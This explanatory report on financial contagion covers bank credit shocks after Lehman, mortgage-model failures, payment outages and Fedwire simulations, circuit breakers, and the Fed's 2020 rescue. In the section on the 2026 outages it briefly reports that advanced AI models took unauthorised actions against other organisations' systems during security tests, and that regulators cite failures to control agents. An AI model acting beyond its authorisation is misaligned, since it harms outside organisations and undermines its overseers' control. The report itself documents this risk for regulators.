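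Chodorow-Reich found that after Lehman failed, firms whose banks were in worse health were less likely to get a loan, paid higher interest when they did, and cut more jobs. Among the small and medium firms in the study, the loss of credit accounted for between one-third and one-half of the fall in employment over the following year. No effect was detectable at the largest firms. Some large firms replaced bank loans by selling bonds, though at high interest rates.

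The comparison could mislead if weak banks had been lending to weak firms. Bernanke describes a German case where this is less likely. Commerzbank lost heavily on its international trading and then cut its lending in Germany, where its customers had nothing to do with the loss. Kilian Huber found that other lenders did not replace the lost credit. Output, employment and productivity stayed lower for years in the firms and regions that had depended most on Commerzbank. This is probably the best evidence that a trading loss inside a bank can cause job losses at unrelated firms.

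The national effect may still have been modest. *Financial shocks, firm credit and the Great Recession* (Mehrotra and Sergeyev, 2021) estimates that tighter credit to firms explains at most 18% of the fall in American employment. That would be up to about 1.6 million of the 8.7 million jobs lost. Tighter credit reduced employment mainly by slowing job creation, especially at new, young and middle-sized firms.

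The two estimates are compatible. Chodorow-Reich's figure applies only to the small and medium firms in the sample and leaves out the jobs that healthier competitors may have gained when those firms shrank. Mehrotra and Sergeyev's figure covers the whole economy, including large firms and firms that hardly borrow. Neither figure includes jobs lost because households couldn't get mortgages or car loans.

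### Financial panic or household debt

Atif Mian and Amir Sufi emphasize homeowners' losses most. A family with a $200,000 house and a $160,000 mortgage has $40,000 of housing wealth, and a 20% fall in house prices removes all of it. Families in this position tend to have few other savings, so they cut spending sharply. Local shops and restaurants then lay off staff, even if their banks are still willing to lend.

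*What Explains the 2007-2009 Drop in Employment?* (2014), by Mian and Sufi, compares American counties to test whether jobs were lost because households spent less. It separates jobs that serve local customers, such as those in restaurants, from jobs in industries that sell across the country. If lower household spending was the cause, local jobs should have fallen more in the counties that lost the most housing wealth, and they did. Mian and Sufi find that tighter credit, the decline in construction and other industry-specific shocks do not explain the pattern.

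Bernanke used statistical methods to reduce 75 daily measures of financial market stress from 2006 to 2012 to four indices, for housing, short-term funding, non-mortgage credit, and bank health. He then tested how well each index helped predict monthly economic data.

The funding and non-mortgage credit indices, which represent the panic, together improved predictions for 9 of 11 economic measures at the 1% significance level. The housing and bank indices together improved predictions for only one measure, orders for business equipment, even at a weaker significance level. A simulation based on the non-mortgage credit index alone had a correlation of 0.90 with actual industrial production, compared with 0.41 for the housing index. For unemployment, the correlations were much closer, at 0.99 and 0.88.

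Bernanke noticed that the extra interest investors demanded on consumer debt rose and fell almost exactly in step with the extra interest on company debt. Households and companies had very different finances, so their ability to repay should not have changed at the same times. A run by frightened investors on both kinds of debt better explains why the two rates moved together.

Both methods can miss important effects. A comparison of counties cannot measure a panic that hits every county at once. Bernanke's method relies on sudden changes, and household debt changes slowly, so the method would find little effect from debt even if the effect were large. Bernanke acknowledges this and accepts that debt worsened the early fall in spending and slowed the recovery. Financial markets may also have reacted to signs of a deeper recession that the monthly figures did not yet show, though Bernanke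 thinks this unlikely.

Bruegel's *Financial panic and the Great Recession* describes the resulting debate between Bernanke and the economist Paul Krugman. Krugman argued that if panic had been the main problem, the economy should have recovered quickly once it ended. Markets were much calmer by mid-2009, but unemployment stayed above 8% until 2012. This is good evidence about the slow recovery, but weaker evidence about the winter of 2008–09, when employment fell fastest and household debts had not suddenly changed.

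The timing suggests that panic was the main reason the recession became so deep, and that household debt was a large part of why it began and lasted. These causes also overlap, because households may stop spending when a lender cuts off their credit. *Household Credit and Employment* studies this effect using credit cuts that began with lenders rather than with local house prices.

The panic account suggests judging a new failure by conditions in funding markets. Warning signs include rising repo haircuts, commercial paper that buyers will not renew, and a widening gap between the rate at which banks lend to one another and the expected central bank rate. These can change in a day. Mian and Sufi's account suggests looking at household debt relative to income and the number of homeowners with little equity, which change over years. An automated failure might start a panic within a week, but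 it cannot create large household debts that quickly. The household figures can therefore be collected before a failure to judge how badly the economy would suffer.

### What ended the panic

For the first year the Federal Reserve mainly lent money. It auctioned loans to banks, extended lending to securities dealers, and supplied dollars to 14 foreign central banks. Stress in funding markets persisted but did not get much worse. Greenlaw and colleagues had warned that a lender short of equity has little use for another loan, since borrowing more to lend more would raise its leverage.

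After Lehman failed, the authorities went much further:

- The Treasury guaranteed money market funds, and the Federal Reserve bought commercial paper directly.
- The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, guaranteed new bank debt.
- Congress authorised up to $700 billion for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, and the Treasury used part of it to buy equity in banks.
- The Federal Reserve lent to investors who bought securities backed by consumer and business loans.
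- In spring 2009 regulators tested whether large banks could survive a worse recession. Banks that fell short had to raise equity or take it from the Treasury.

Funding markets were much calmer by the end of 2008, and markets for other credit recovered during 2009. Bernanke concludes that the measures probably prevented a much deeper recession. However, he was defending decisions he had helped make, and he found mixed results when he tried to link particular measures to falls in market stress, partly because so many were introduced together. The case for new equity is easier to make with arithmetic. At leverage of 9.5, each $100 billion of new equity lets lenders keep $950 billion of assets, of which about $440 billion would be credit to households, firms and other outside borrowers.

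### Crashes with and without borrowed money

The American experience fits the pattern that Taylor, Schularick and Jorda (2015) found in *Leveraged Bubbles*, a study of house and share price bubbles in 17 countries over 140 years. When credit had grown rapidly during a bubble, a financial crisis was more likely, and the recession after the crash tended to be deeper and the recovery slower. Housing bubbles financed by credit were especially dangerous. Some other bubbles burst with little effect on the economy.

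The dot-com crash differed from the 2008 crisis in that larger losses came with a milder recession. The Nasdaq index fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and its companies lost about $5 trillion of market value, more than 12 times the mortgage losses that Greenlaw and colleagues estimated. The United States had a recession from March to November 2001, but output barely fell. Unemployment rose from about 4% to a little over 6%, compared with a rise from 5% to 10% after 2007.

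After the dot-com crash, technology and telecoms companies cut their investment sharply, and total employment did not regain its earlier peak until 2005. But most people had bought the shares with their own money, and banks remained able to lend. When the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, households could borrow to buy homes and cars, which supported the economy while business investment was weak.

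Long-run comparisons like this have limits because whatever caused a credit boom may also have deepened the recession, and because economists find it much easier to identify a bubble after it bursts. Even so, the result agrees with the evidence from individual firms and with how leverage works.

A credit boom can be hard to stop even when policymakers know it is dangerous. Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2016) cite a calculation that raising interest rates enough to prevent the American housing boom would have caused a worse slowdown than the Great Recession did. They call such estimates imprecise, and other economists favour acting earlier.

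### How far the models were to blame

In the 1990s, mortgage lenders began using programs that estimated the chance of default from a borrower's credit score, deposit and other data. Within minutes, the programs approved the application or referred it to a human underwriter. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen found that these programs accepted larger debts relative to income than human underwriters had, because income added little to the predictions. They did not find that this caused the later surge in house prices, but they thought it may have allowed the boom to grow.

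A prediction can also become wrong because people change their behaviour. Rajan, Seru and Vig studied models built on mortgages from years when lenders sold fewer of their loans. As lenders sold more, they had less reason to check things that did not appear in the data, such as whether a borrower's job was secure. Borrowers with a given credit score became riskier, so the models underestimated defaults. The error was largest for borrowers with low scores and little paperwork.

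Models for mortgage securities had to estimate how likely loans were to default together. Suppose a security contains 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and its safest slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of this is less than one in a thousand.

Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall across the whole country. If they do, each mortgage has a 37% chance of default; otherwise, the chance is 7%. The average is still 10%, but the safest slice now loses money about one time in ten. A lender with records only from years of rising prices would see a default rate of 7% and have no reason to suspect it could rise to 37%.

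Banks often used a formula called the Gaussian copula, which summarised the links between loans in one or a few correlation figures. Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed people who ran such models and found that many distrusted them but kept using the formula because risk controls, communication between firms and even bonuses depended on it.

Rating agencies used related methods. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA, its top rating, in 2006. Collateralised debt obligations did worst. They repackaged the riskier slices of many mortgage securities, so they relied twice on the same assumption about house prices. Ordinary AAA mortgage securities did much better. Ospina and Uhlig found that they had lost only 2.3% on average by 2013. In February 2008, however, an index of AAA slices of recent subprime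 mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) stood at about 64 cents on the dollar. Much of that fall came from fear and a shortage of buyers.

Using risk models also gave lenders a reason to shrink at the same time. Many financial firms calculate value at risk, an estimate of a loss they should exceed only rarely, and hold enough equity to cover it. If value at risk is $4 for each $100 of assets, a firm can hold assets worth up to 25 times its equity. If it doubles to $8, the limit falls to 12.5 times. Greenlaw and colleagues report that value at risk at four large investment banks doubled between May 2006 and November 2007. The banks had not yet shrunk their balance sheets, so most of the adjustment was still to come.

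*Tumbling Tower of Babel* compares these products to portfolio insurance in 1987 because both seemed to remove risk but only moved it elsewhere, while borrowing increased it. Both did create a false sense of safety, but portfolio insurers followed a rule for when to sell, whereas no formula required banks to buy mortgage securities.

There are good reasons not to blame the models too much. In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated that lenders would lose about 17% on subprime mortgages if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years. That estimate was reasonable, but the analysts gave such a fall in prices only a 5% chance, which was a human judgement. Irish banks kept most of their property loans instead of selling them as rated securities, and they still collapsed. Brookings' *The Origins of the Financial Crisis* (2008) covers rating agencies and failed risk management alongside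 looser lending standards, high leverage and short-term borrowing.

A housing boom and bust could probably have happened without the models. But the models let lenders approve risky loans faster and made cautious investors around the world willing to fund those loans. They also led many firms that seemed to be making separate decisions to rely on the same assumption, that house prices would not fall much nationwide.

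A real coding error from the same period did far less harm. The *Financial Times* reported in 2008 that Moody's, because of a programming mistake, had given AAA ratings to some complex debt products that should have been rated up to four grades lower. The mistake affected a few billion dollars of investments.

### Why the slow error did more harm

Knight Capital's faulty program lost money from the first minute, so its staff knew within the hour that something was wrong. A lender that underestimates mortgage defaults, by contrast, makes a profit at first. While house prices rose, borrowers in difficulty could sell or refinance, so few defaulted. For several years, the low default rate made lenders' models look accurate, which encouraged more lending and pushed prices up further.

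The delay let a small percentage error grow into a huge sum. Losses of $400 billion were about 3.6% of the $11 trillion in American home mortgages, but nearly 900 times Knight's loss. No trading program could have built up positions of that size in a morning, because its broker would have run out of money or the exchange would have stopped it.

The mortgage failure was much harder to reverse than the flash crash. After the flash crash, prices returned to a level investors had considered reasonable half an hour earlier, and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. House prices in 2006 were already inflated, so there was no sound recent price to return to. Nobody could cancel millions of mortgages after the sellers had spent the money and the buyers had moved in.

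Knight's rivals could take over its work because they had not made the same error. In 2008 many large lenders had lost money on similar loans, and a firm that lost its bank often found other banks cutting back on lending too. In the dot-com years many investors also made the same error, gradually overpricing shares, but most of the loss fell on people who had not borrowed to buy.

To find an error like this, an assessor has to look for an assumption that many lenders share and work out what each would lose if it were false, because the error will not show up as unusual losses at any one firm. For mortgages, data for this was available years before the crisis. The foreclosure records that Greenlaw and colleagues used in 2008 came from regional housing busts of the 1980s and 1990s.

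## Do payments and settlement keep working?

A failed payment system can harm employers within a day, even if no prices fall, whereas the mortgage losses of 2008 built up over years and took months to reach them. Suppose a firm has $1 million in the bank and owes $200,000 in wages on Friday. If the bank's computers stop on Thursday night, the staff go unpaid, even though the firm and the bank are both solvent. Clearing, which works out what each side of a trade owes, can also fail, as can settlement, which moves the money and the securities. If either stops, sellers don't get cash they may have promised to someone else.

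Most outages delay payments by a few hours and do little harm. The danger rises when payments arrive after the day they are due, because banks then need overnight loans and people start to miss bills.

### How one bank's outage drains the others

Banks pay each other out of reserves, the money they keep at the central bank. American banks send many of their large payments through Fedwire, a Federal Reserve payment system that carried about $2.8 trillion on an average day in 2018. Banks rely on payments they receive during the day to cover much of what they send.

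*The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) gives the example of a bank that has $50 of reserves and must pay out $200. It expects $100 from each of two other banks, so it should finish the day with $50. If one of them cannot send its payment, the bank has only $150 and must find another $50. If it cannot, the bank waiting for the $200 will be short as well.

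A bank with an outage keeps receiving money because Fedwire credits a payment to the recipient's account when the sender requests it, even if the recipient's computers are down. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, call such a bank a "liquidity black hole".

### The Bank of New York in 1985

In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government bonds for the big Wall Street brokers. When a seller's bonds arrived, the Federal Reserve automatically took the price out of the bank's reserve account. The bank normally got the money back soon afterwards by passing the bonds on to the buyer.

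According to *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015), a record number of trades on Wednesday 20 November took the bank's new software past 32,000 transactions, where a flaw made it fail and damaged the database. On Thursday the bank could not tell the Federal Reserve where to send the bonds. Bonds kept arriving, and the bank kept paying for them with money it did not have.

The bank's overdraft passed $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and was nearly $30 billion by 8:30 p.m. The New York Fed kept Fedwire open until 2:15 a.m. so that the bank could borrow elsewhere and deliver as many bonds as it could. It then lent the bank $22.6 billion overnight, or 150% of the bank's assets. The customers' government bonds and the bank's own assets secured the loan. The bank paid 7.5%, so one night's interest comes to about $4.7 million.

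The system was still not fully working on Friday, and by 11 a.m. the bank had a new overdraft of $2 billion. The New York Fed stopped accepting bonds for the bank's account for about an hour and a half. The bank fixed the fault later that day and repaid the loan.

Volcker (1985), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that such interruptions usually last minutes or hours and have little effect, and that even this one had caused "minimal disruption" to the market. He said that if the Fed had refused to pay for the incoming bonds, other firms would have run short of cash and other banks would probably have gone into overdraft. He was defending the Fed's decision, but Friday's halt gives his argument some support. The New York Fed's president testified that the halt made other firms less willing and able to transfer securities among themselves, although it affected deliveries to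 only one bank and was over by midday.

### A simulated attack on a large bank

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee used Fedwire records from 2018 to estimate what would happen if an attack stopped one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a day. The basic version assumed that every other bank made the same payments it had actually made that day. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day far enough below their usual level.

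On average, about 6% of banks became impaired, but they included some of the largest and together held about 38% of bank assets, excluding the attacked bank. An impaired bank has not failed and may only need to borrow overnight.

In another version, banks reacted to the missing money. Each stopped paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceeded its incoming ones by more than they ever had in 2018. This barely changed the number of impaired banks, but the banks that hoarded held back payments worth about three-quarters of a day's GDP. The lost output would be smaller than that, because Fedwire carries more than 30 times daily GDP on a normal day and most of the held-back payments were transfers between banks rather than payments for customers.

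Longer outages are disproportionately worse. The average shortage of reserves grew about eightfold, from $122 billion on the first day to $1 trillion by the fifth. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) point out that attackers can choose when to act, unlike computer faults, which occur at random. The damage was about 11% greater on the worst days of the calendar, and an attacker who knew the worst date for a particular bank could add another 38%.

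The simulation assumes that the attacked bank cannot send any payments by other means all day. Real banks have emergency procedures, which helped during a real attack.

### A real attack on a payments supplier

Kotidis and Schreft studied an attack lasting several days on a technology company that connected more than 50 American banks and credit unions to Fedwire. The company's name and the dates of the attack are confidential. When the company discovered the attack, it took its own systems offline, which cut those banks off. Other banks could still send payments as usual, so the researchers compared what the two groups sent to the same recipients on the same days.

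| | Fall in number of payments | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 33% | 46% |
| Middle of the attack, on average | 13% | 20% |
| Last day | 11% | 18% |

Without substitutes, the fall would have been 100%. The banks switched to slower methods, such as a website or a telephone line that usually accepts three payments per call, but only users Fedwire had authorised in advance could use them. Only 74% of the affected banks sent anything on the first day, compared with 93% normally.

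The data also show the draining effect. The affected banks' reserves rose 16% relative to those of other banks, while the banks that usually received their payments ran short. Smaller recipients tended to borrow from the Federal Reserve and larger ones from the market, while the very largest used their reserves. Fedwire also stayed open late, which let these recipients pay in the evening and largely avoid passing the shortage on.

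In all, the attack disrupted 0.32% of the value of Fedwire payments on its worst day. Emergency procedures cut the effect by more than half, Kotidis and Schreft reported in the published 2025 version of their paper. Without those procedures, the figure would still have been only 0.7%, because the country's largest banks did not depend on this supplier. The result is encouraging about substitutes, but it cannot rule out the damage that Eisenbach and his colleagues expect from losing a top-five bank.

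### ICBC and CrowdStrike

On 8 November 2023 criminals used ransomware against the New York broker of the Chinese bank ICBC. The broker settled trades in US government bonds for other firms. It disconnected its systems and, Bloomberg reported, had to send settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Unsettled trades left it temporarily owing $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the successor to the Bank of New York. Reuters reported that the debt was many times the broker's capital and that ICBC supplied cash to cover it.

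Some traders partly blamed the attack for weak demand at a government bond auction the next day, but the market kept working. The broker was a small part of it, and clients could send their trades through competitors. A broker without a rich parent company might have failed, even if all its trades were sound.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 affected far more organisations. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some bank employees could not log in. Fedwire and the main stock exchanges kept running.

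The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. That is about 0.02% of a year's US output, and companies outside finance bore much of the loss. The update crashed computers without altering the banks' records, so work could resume as soon as the machines restarted.

### The outages of November 2026 and AI-assisted attacks

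Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technology failures hit American companies and public services. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, air traffic control and Microsoft's email among those affected. According to Here & Now's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026), there was no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by cyberattacks.

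A week later, officials blamed the outages on a common cause, a rush to fix security flaws (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). AI has helped to find many of these flaws, and installing the fixes quickly can itself break systems (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Organisations with no connection to one another may therefore break their own systems in the same week, so outages can cluster even without a shared supplier or an attacker.

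JPMorgan is the largest American bank, so a full day in which it could not send large payments would have resembled the simulation. But the reports describe delays for customers, which are a much smaller problem. Headlines may not distinguish an outage in a bank's app from one in its connection to Fedwire, so an assessor should check which was affected.

Fixing software flaws slowly is dangerous too. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that ICBC's broker had left a server exposed to a known flaw, although a fix had been available for about a month. AI shortens the time a firm can safely wait to apply a fix. MLex's *Don't ignore frontier AI's financial stability risks, UK central bank warns* (2026) quotes the Bank of England's July 2026 warning that models were "increasingly capable of identifying and exploiting software vulnerabilities at greater scale".

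In August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. He asked firms to prepare for attacks that disrupt several of them at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Martin also reports that advanced models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during security tests by AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute.

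The Bank of England judged in November that cyber and operational risks had "risen significantly", citing more sophisticated AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download, and recent failures to control agents. Its 2027 resilience test will include an attack scenario based on the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88% of responding firms expected these models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. These expectations are weak evidence of how likely a long outage is.

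### How long before the harm begins

To judge an outage, an assessor needs to find out how long it will last, whether the records are intact, whether substitutes exist, and whether many firms share the failed supplier.

The Bank of England's financial stability committee says firms should be able to complete important payments by the end of the day they are due. Past outages suggest that the risk to banks begins at about this deadline. Harm to households and employers usually takes a little longer to appear.

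| Outage | Time without normal service | Harm outside finance |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's main system for large payments, October 2014 | About nine hours | Some home buyers had to wait for their keys |
| Bank of New York, November 1985 | More than a day | None visible |
| NatWest, RBS and Ulster Bank, June 2012 | About a week, and three weeks at Ulster Bank | Some people missed mortgage payments, and some employers could not pay wages |
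| Ireland's main banks, 1970 | More than six months | The economy kept growing |

In 2014 the Bank of England kept its payment system open into the evening and settled the delayed payments the same day. The 2012 failure at the RBS group followed a faulty software update and affected more than 6.5 million British customers. It caused hardship but had no clear effect on national output. Other banks were working normally, and many customers could borrow from relatives or use another account.

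The Irish case involved a labour dispute, not a computer fault, but it is the best evidence on a very long bank closure. People kept writing cheques that no bank could clear until the dispute ended, and shopkeepers and publicans accepted them from customers they knew. The economist Antoin Murphy found that this worked well for months. The same arrangement would be much harder today, because supermarket staff do not know their customers and few people carry chequebooks.

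A firm's savings give it only limited protection when payments fail. The JPMorgan Chase Institute found in 2016 that the typical small American business held enough cash to cover 27 days of spending, and a quarter of small businesses had enough for fewer than 13. That cash helps a firm whose customers cannot pay it, but the firm may be unable to use the money if its own bank is down.

The evidence therefore suggests that an outage of a few hours does little harm, but that other banks come under strain if payments miss the end of the day. Some households and employers will be in difficulty within several days, or sooner if the outage falls on a payday. A whole economy would probably suffer measurable damage only if a large share of payments stopped for a week or more. That estimate is uncertain because no rich country seems to have lost its main electronic payment system for that long.

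### Records, substitutes and suppliers

Damaged records can turn a short outage into a long one. A bank with sound records can resume payments as soon as its computers restart, but if an attacker has changed the balances, it must first work out who owns what. Sending payments in the meantime could make things worse, because Fedwire payments are final and the bank cannot simply take back a wrong one. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 exercise on damaged data in retail payments. Afterwards, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee updated its limit on payment delays and accepted that a bank with damaged data may do less harm by waiting.

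A substitute is useful only if it can carry enough payments. A bank that sends 9,000 payments a day would need 3,000 telephone calls at three payments per call, so it has to choose the most important payments. During the supplier attack, banks sent their largest payments first, which kept reserves moving between banks. But wages and small suppliers' bills are not large payments, so the assessor should check the number of payments getting through as well as their value.

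Customers of one failed bank can turn to another, but not if both depend on the same supplier. In a simulation by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee of an attack on a supplier shared by several large and medium-sized banks, banks holding an average of 60% of assets became impaired. A bank cannot easily keep a second supplier in reserve because, as Kotidis and Schreft explain, the systems are expensive and do not work together.

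Outsiders often cannot tell which banks share a supplier, and the banks may not know either. In 2026 the Bank of England began testing how firms would cope with losing a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing over the internet. It plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. Until then, an assessor may have to ask each large bank which suppliers it could not operate for a day without.

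## Can anyone stop it in time?

A backstop has to suit the cause of the failure and take effect before the loss spreads. An exchange can stop trading within a second, but that doesn't give anyone the cash to meet a margin call. A central bank can supply that cash by creating unlimited amounts of its own currency, but it has usually taken days to decide to do so.

### Which tool stops which failure

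| What is going wrong | Tool | What the tool cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| A program keeps sending bad orders | Order limit or kill switch at the firm | Undo the trades already made |
| Prices collapse because buyers have stepped back | Price bands or a market-wide halt | Supply cash, or change bad news |
| A sound institution runs short of cash | Central bank loan against collateral | Restore lost equity |
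| Many investors have to sell the same asset | Central bank purchases of that asset | Rescue holders if the low price is justified |
| Depositors are leaving a bank | Guarantee of deposits | Remove the bank's losses |
| Lenders have lost too much equity to keep lending | New equity, from investors or the government | Arrive quickly |

A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. At Knight Capital, a working limit of $100 million would have stopped the program after about 40 seconds, though Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought. A kill switch can do harm if it cuts off a market maker that has bought shares but not yet sold the futures that offset the risk.

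A trading halt can make a cash shortage worse. If a fund plans to sell shares to meet a $10 million margin call due tomorrow morning, a halt stops the sale, but the fund still owes the money.

A central bank loan gives a bank cash but doesn't reverse its losses. If a bank with $100 of assets and $95 of debt loses $7, it has $93 of assets and still owes $95. If the central bank then lends it $10, it has $103 of assets and owes $105. It can pay depositors who want to leave, but it is still $2 short of covering its debts. The central bank can also restore equity by buying assets, because a higher price benefits everyone who holds them, but the gain lasts only if the price was low because there were too few buyers.

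None of these tools repairs a bank's computers. In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden asks whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's 2022 "Power Banking" programme.

### American price bands and halts

US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the previous year's crash. They first halted trading on 27 October 1997, at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow had fallen 350 points, or about 4.5%. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, the view at the time was that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the threat of an early close may have added to the selling.

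The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%, which the Dow did not reach in the flash crash of May 2010. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. Since the 2012 reform, a 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall at any time closes the market for the day.

Regulators also approved price bands for single securities, and exchanges phased them in from 2013. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. Exchanges reject trades outside the band, and if the market stays at its edge for 15 seconds, they pause trading in that security for five minutes. Under this rule, Accenture could not have traded at one cent. Brogaard and Roshak studied the bands as exchanges introduced them and found that extreme price moves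 became rarer and milder.

The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when they caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, and some funds' prices fell far below the value of their holdings. Exchanges later changed how they reopen paused securities. In March 2020, funds that reopened with price limits and extra time to find a price were less likely to pause again.

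The market-wide halt had its main test that month, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices were then less volatile. But share prices are usually most volatile just after the opening, so some of the calming would probably have happened anyway. The group was also judging its own rules. The halts did not stop the decline, since the index fell further after each one.

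Researchers disagree about whether a circuit breaker can bring on the fall it is meant to interrupt, known as the magnet effect. An investor who needs to sell during the day would normally spread the sales out, but may sell everything at once if a halt looks likely, to avoid being locked in. This pushes the price towards the trigger. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* and found that volatility rises sharply as the price nears the trigger. Market data supported their model. They also found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

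The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed to 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and then reversed, and to 16 March, when the fall stopped short of 13%. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left little time for a rush to sell. Nobody has tested the 20% trigger, where the fear of being locked in should be strongest.

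### Four days in China

China's stock market fell by almost half in the summer of 2015, and on 1 January 2016 regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker to steady it. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index would pause trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached the 5% trigger at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index reached the 7% trigger at 1:33. On 7 January, trading first halted at 9:42 a.m., and the market closed for the day at 9:58, about a minute after reopening. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

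Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, examined second-by-second trading in Chinese index futures. As the index neared a level that would trigger a trading halt, sudden large price jumps became more likely, but ordinary volatility and the chance that the next price would be lower did not rise. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of waiting orders did not grow to match. The researchers also studied a period without a circuit breaker in which the index moved far enough that it would have triggered a halt. Distance from the trigger levels had no clear effect on jumps then, so the circuit breaker is the likely cause of the increase.

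The evidence comes from only two days of halts, and the rule does not explain the whole fall. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news on those days, but investors were worried about weak manufacturing and a falling currency. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The market kept falling later in January without a circuit breaker. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, conclude only that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed its adjustment to a new price.

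China had repeated the American mistake of 1997 by setting its two triggers too close together, only two percentage points apart. The second trigger closed the market, so investors had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed after the first halt. The first two American triggers are now six points apart, and the second brings only another 15-minute pause.

### The rush for cash in March 2020

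While share trading in New York kept halting and restarting, a more dangerous problem developed in US government bonds. Investors normally buy these bonds when they are frightened, but from about 9 March 2020 they sold them to get cash. Foreign holders sold roughly $300 billion that month, and bond funds sold to repay investors who were leaving. Hedge funds had bought government bonds with repo loans and sold matching futures to profit from small price gaps between the two. When prices swung, they faced margin calls on the futures and had to sell bonds too.

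The panic began with the pandemic rather than an automated failure, though margin calls and leverage limits made it worse. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from about 0.5% on 9 March to 1.2% on 18 March. Average 30-year mortgage rates rose from 3.29% to 3.65% in the two weeks to 19 March, even though the Federal Reserve had cut its own rate by a full percentage point. Mortgage rates rose partly because lenders had more applications than they could process.

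The Federal Reserve first tried lending, offering up to $1.5 trillion in short-term repo loans on 12 March. Bond dealers took only a small part of it because they already held more bonds than they wanted, and borrowing would not reduce their holdings. On 15 March the Fed promised to buy at least $500 billion of government bonds and $200 billion of mortgage securities, and on 23 March it removed the limit. By the end of April, its holdings of government bonds had risen by more than $1.4 trillion.

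Companies also struggled to borrow. In February, financially strong companies paid about one percentage point more than the government to borrow. By 23 March they paid about four points more, and that three-point increase equals $30 million a year on a $1 billion bond. Riskier companies could hardly sell bonds for most of March, and the cruise operator Carnival had to pay 11.5% at the start of April.

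On 23 March the Federal Reserve also said that it would buy company bonds. Borrowing costs began to fall at once, although the Fed bought no bonds until May and eventually bought only about $14 billion. Most of the fall came from the promise, because investors no longer feared being unable to sell. Boeing, which had been seeking government help, raised $25 billion from private investors on 30 April instead.

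The Federal Reserve's rescue prevented a credit crisis on top of the recession. Without it, many companies would have faced interest rates like those of 23 March or worse, just as their sales were disappearing, and some sound firms would probably have failed because they couldn't get a loan. It is hard to say how many, because Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief package in the same week. The rescue could not prevent the recession itself, and unemployment still reached almost 15% in April, mainly because people stayed at home and businesses closed.

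### How fast a run can go

| Failure | How fast it grew | How long the response took |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | $150 million of unwanted positions a minute | 45 minutes |
| UK gilts, 2022 | At least £50 billion of sales expected within days | Three trading days |
| US government bonds, 2020 | Ten-year yield up by over half a point in nine days | Six days, and 14 for unlimited purchases |
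| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | $42 billion of withdrawals in one day | More than three days |

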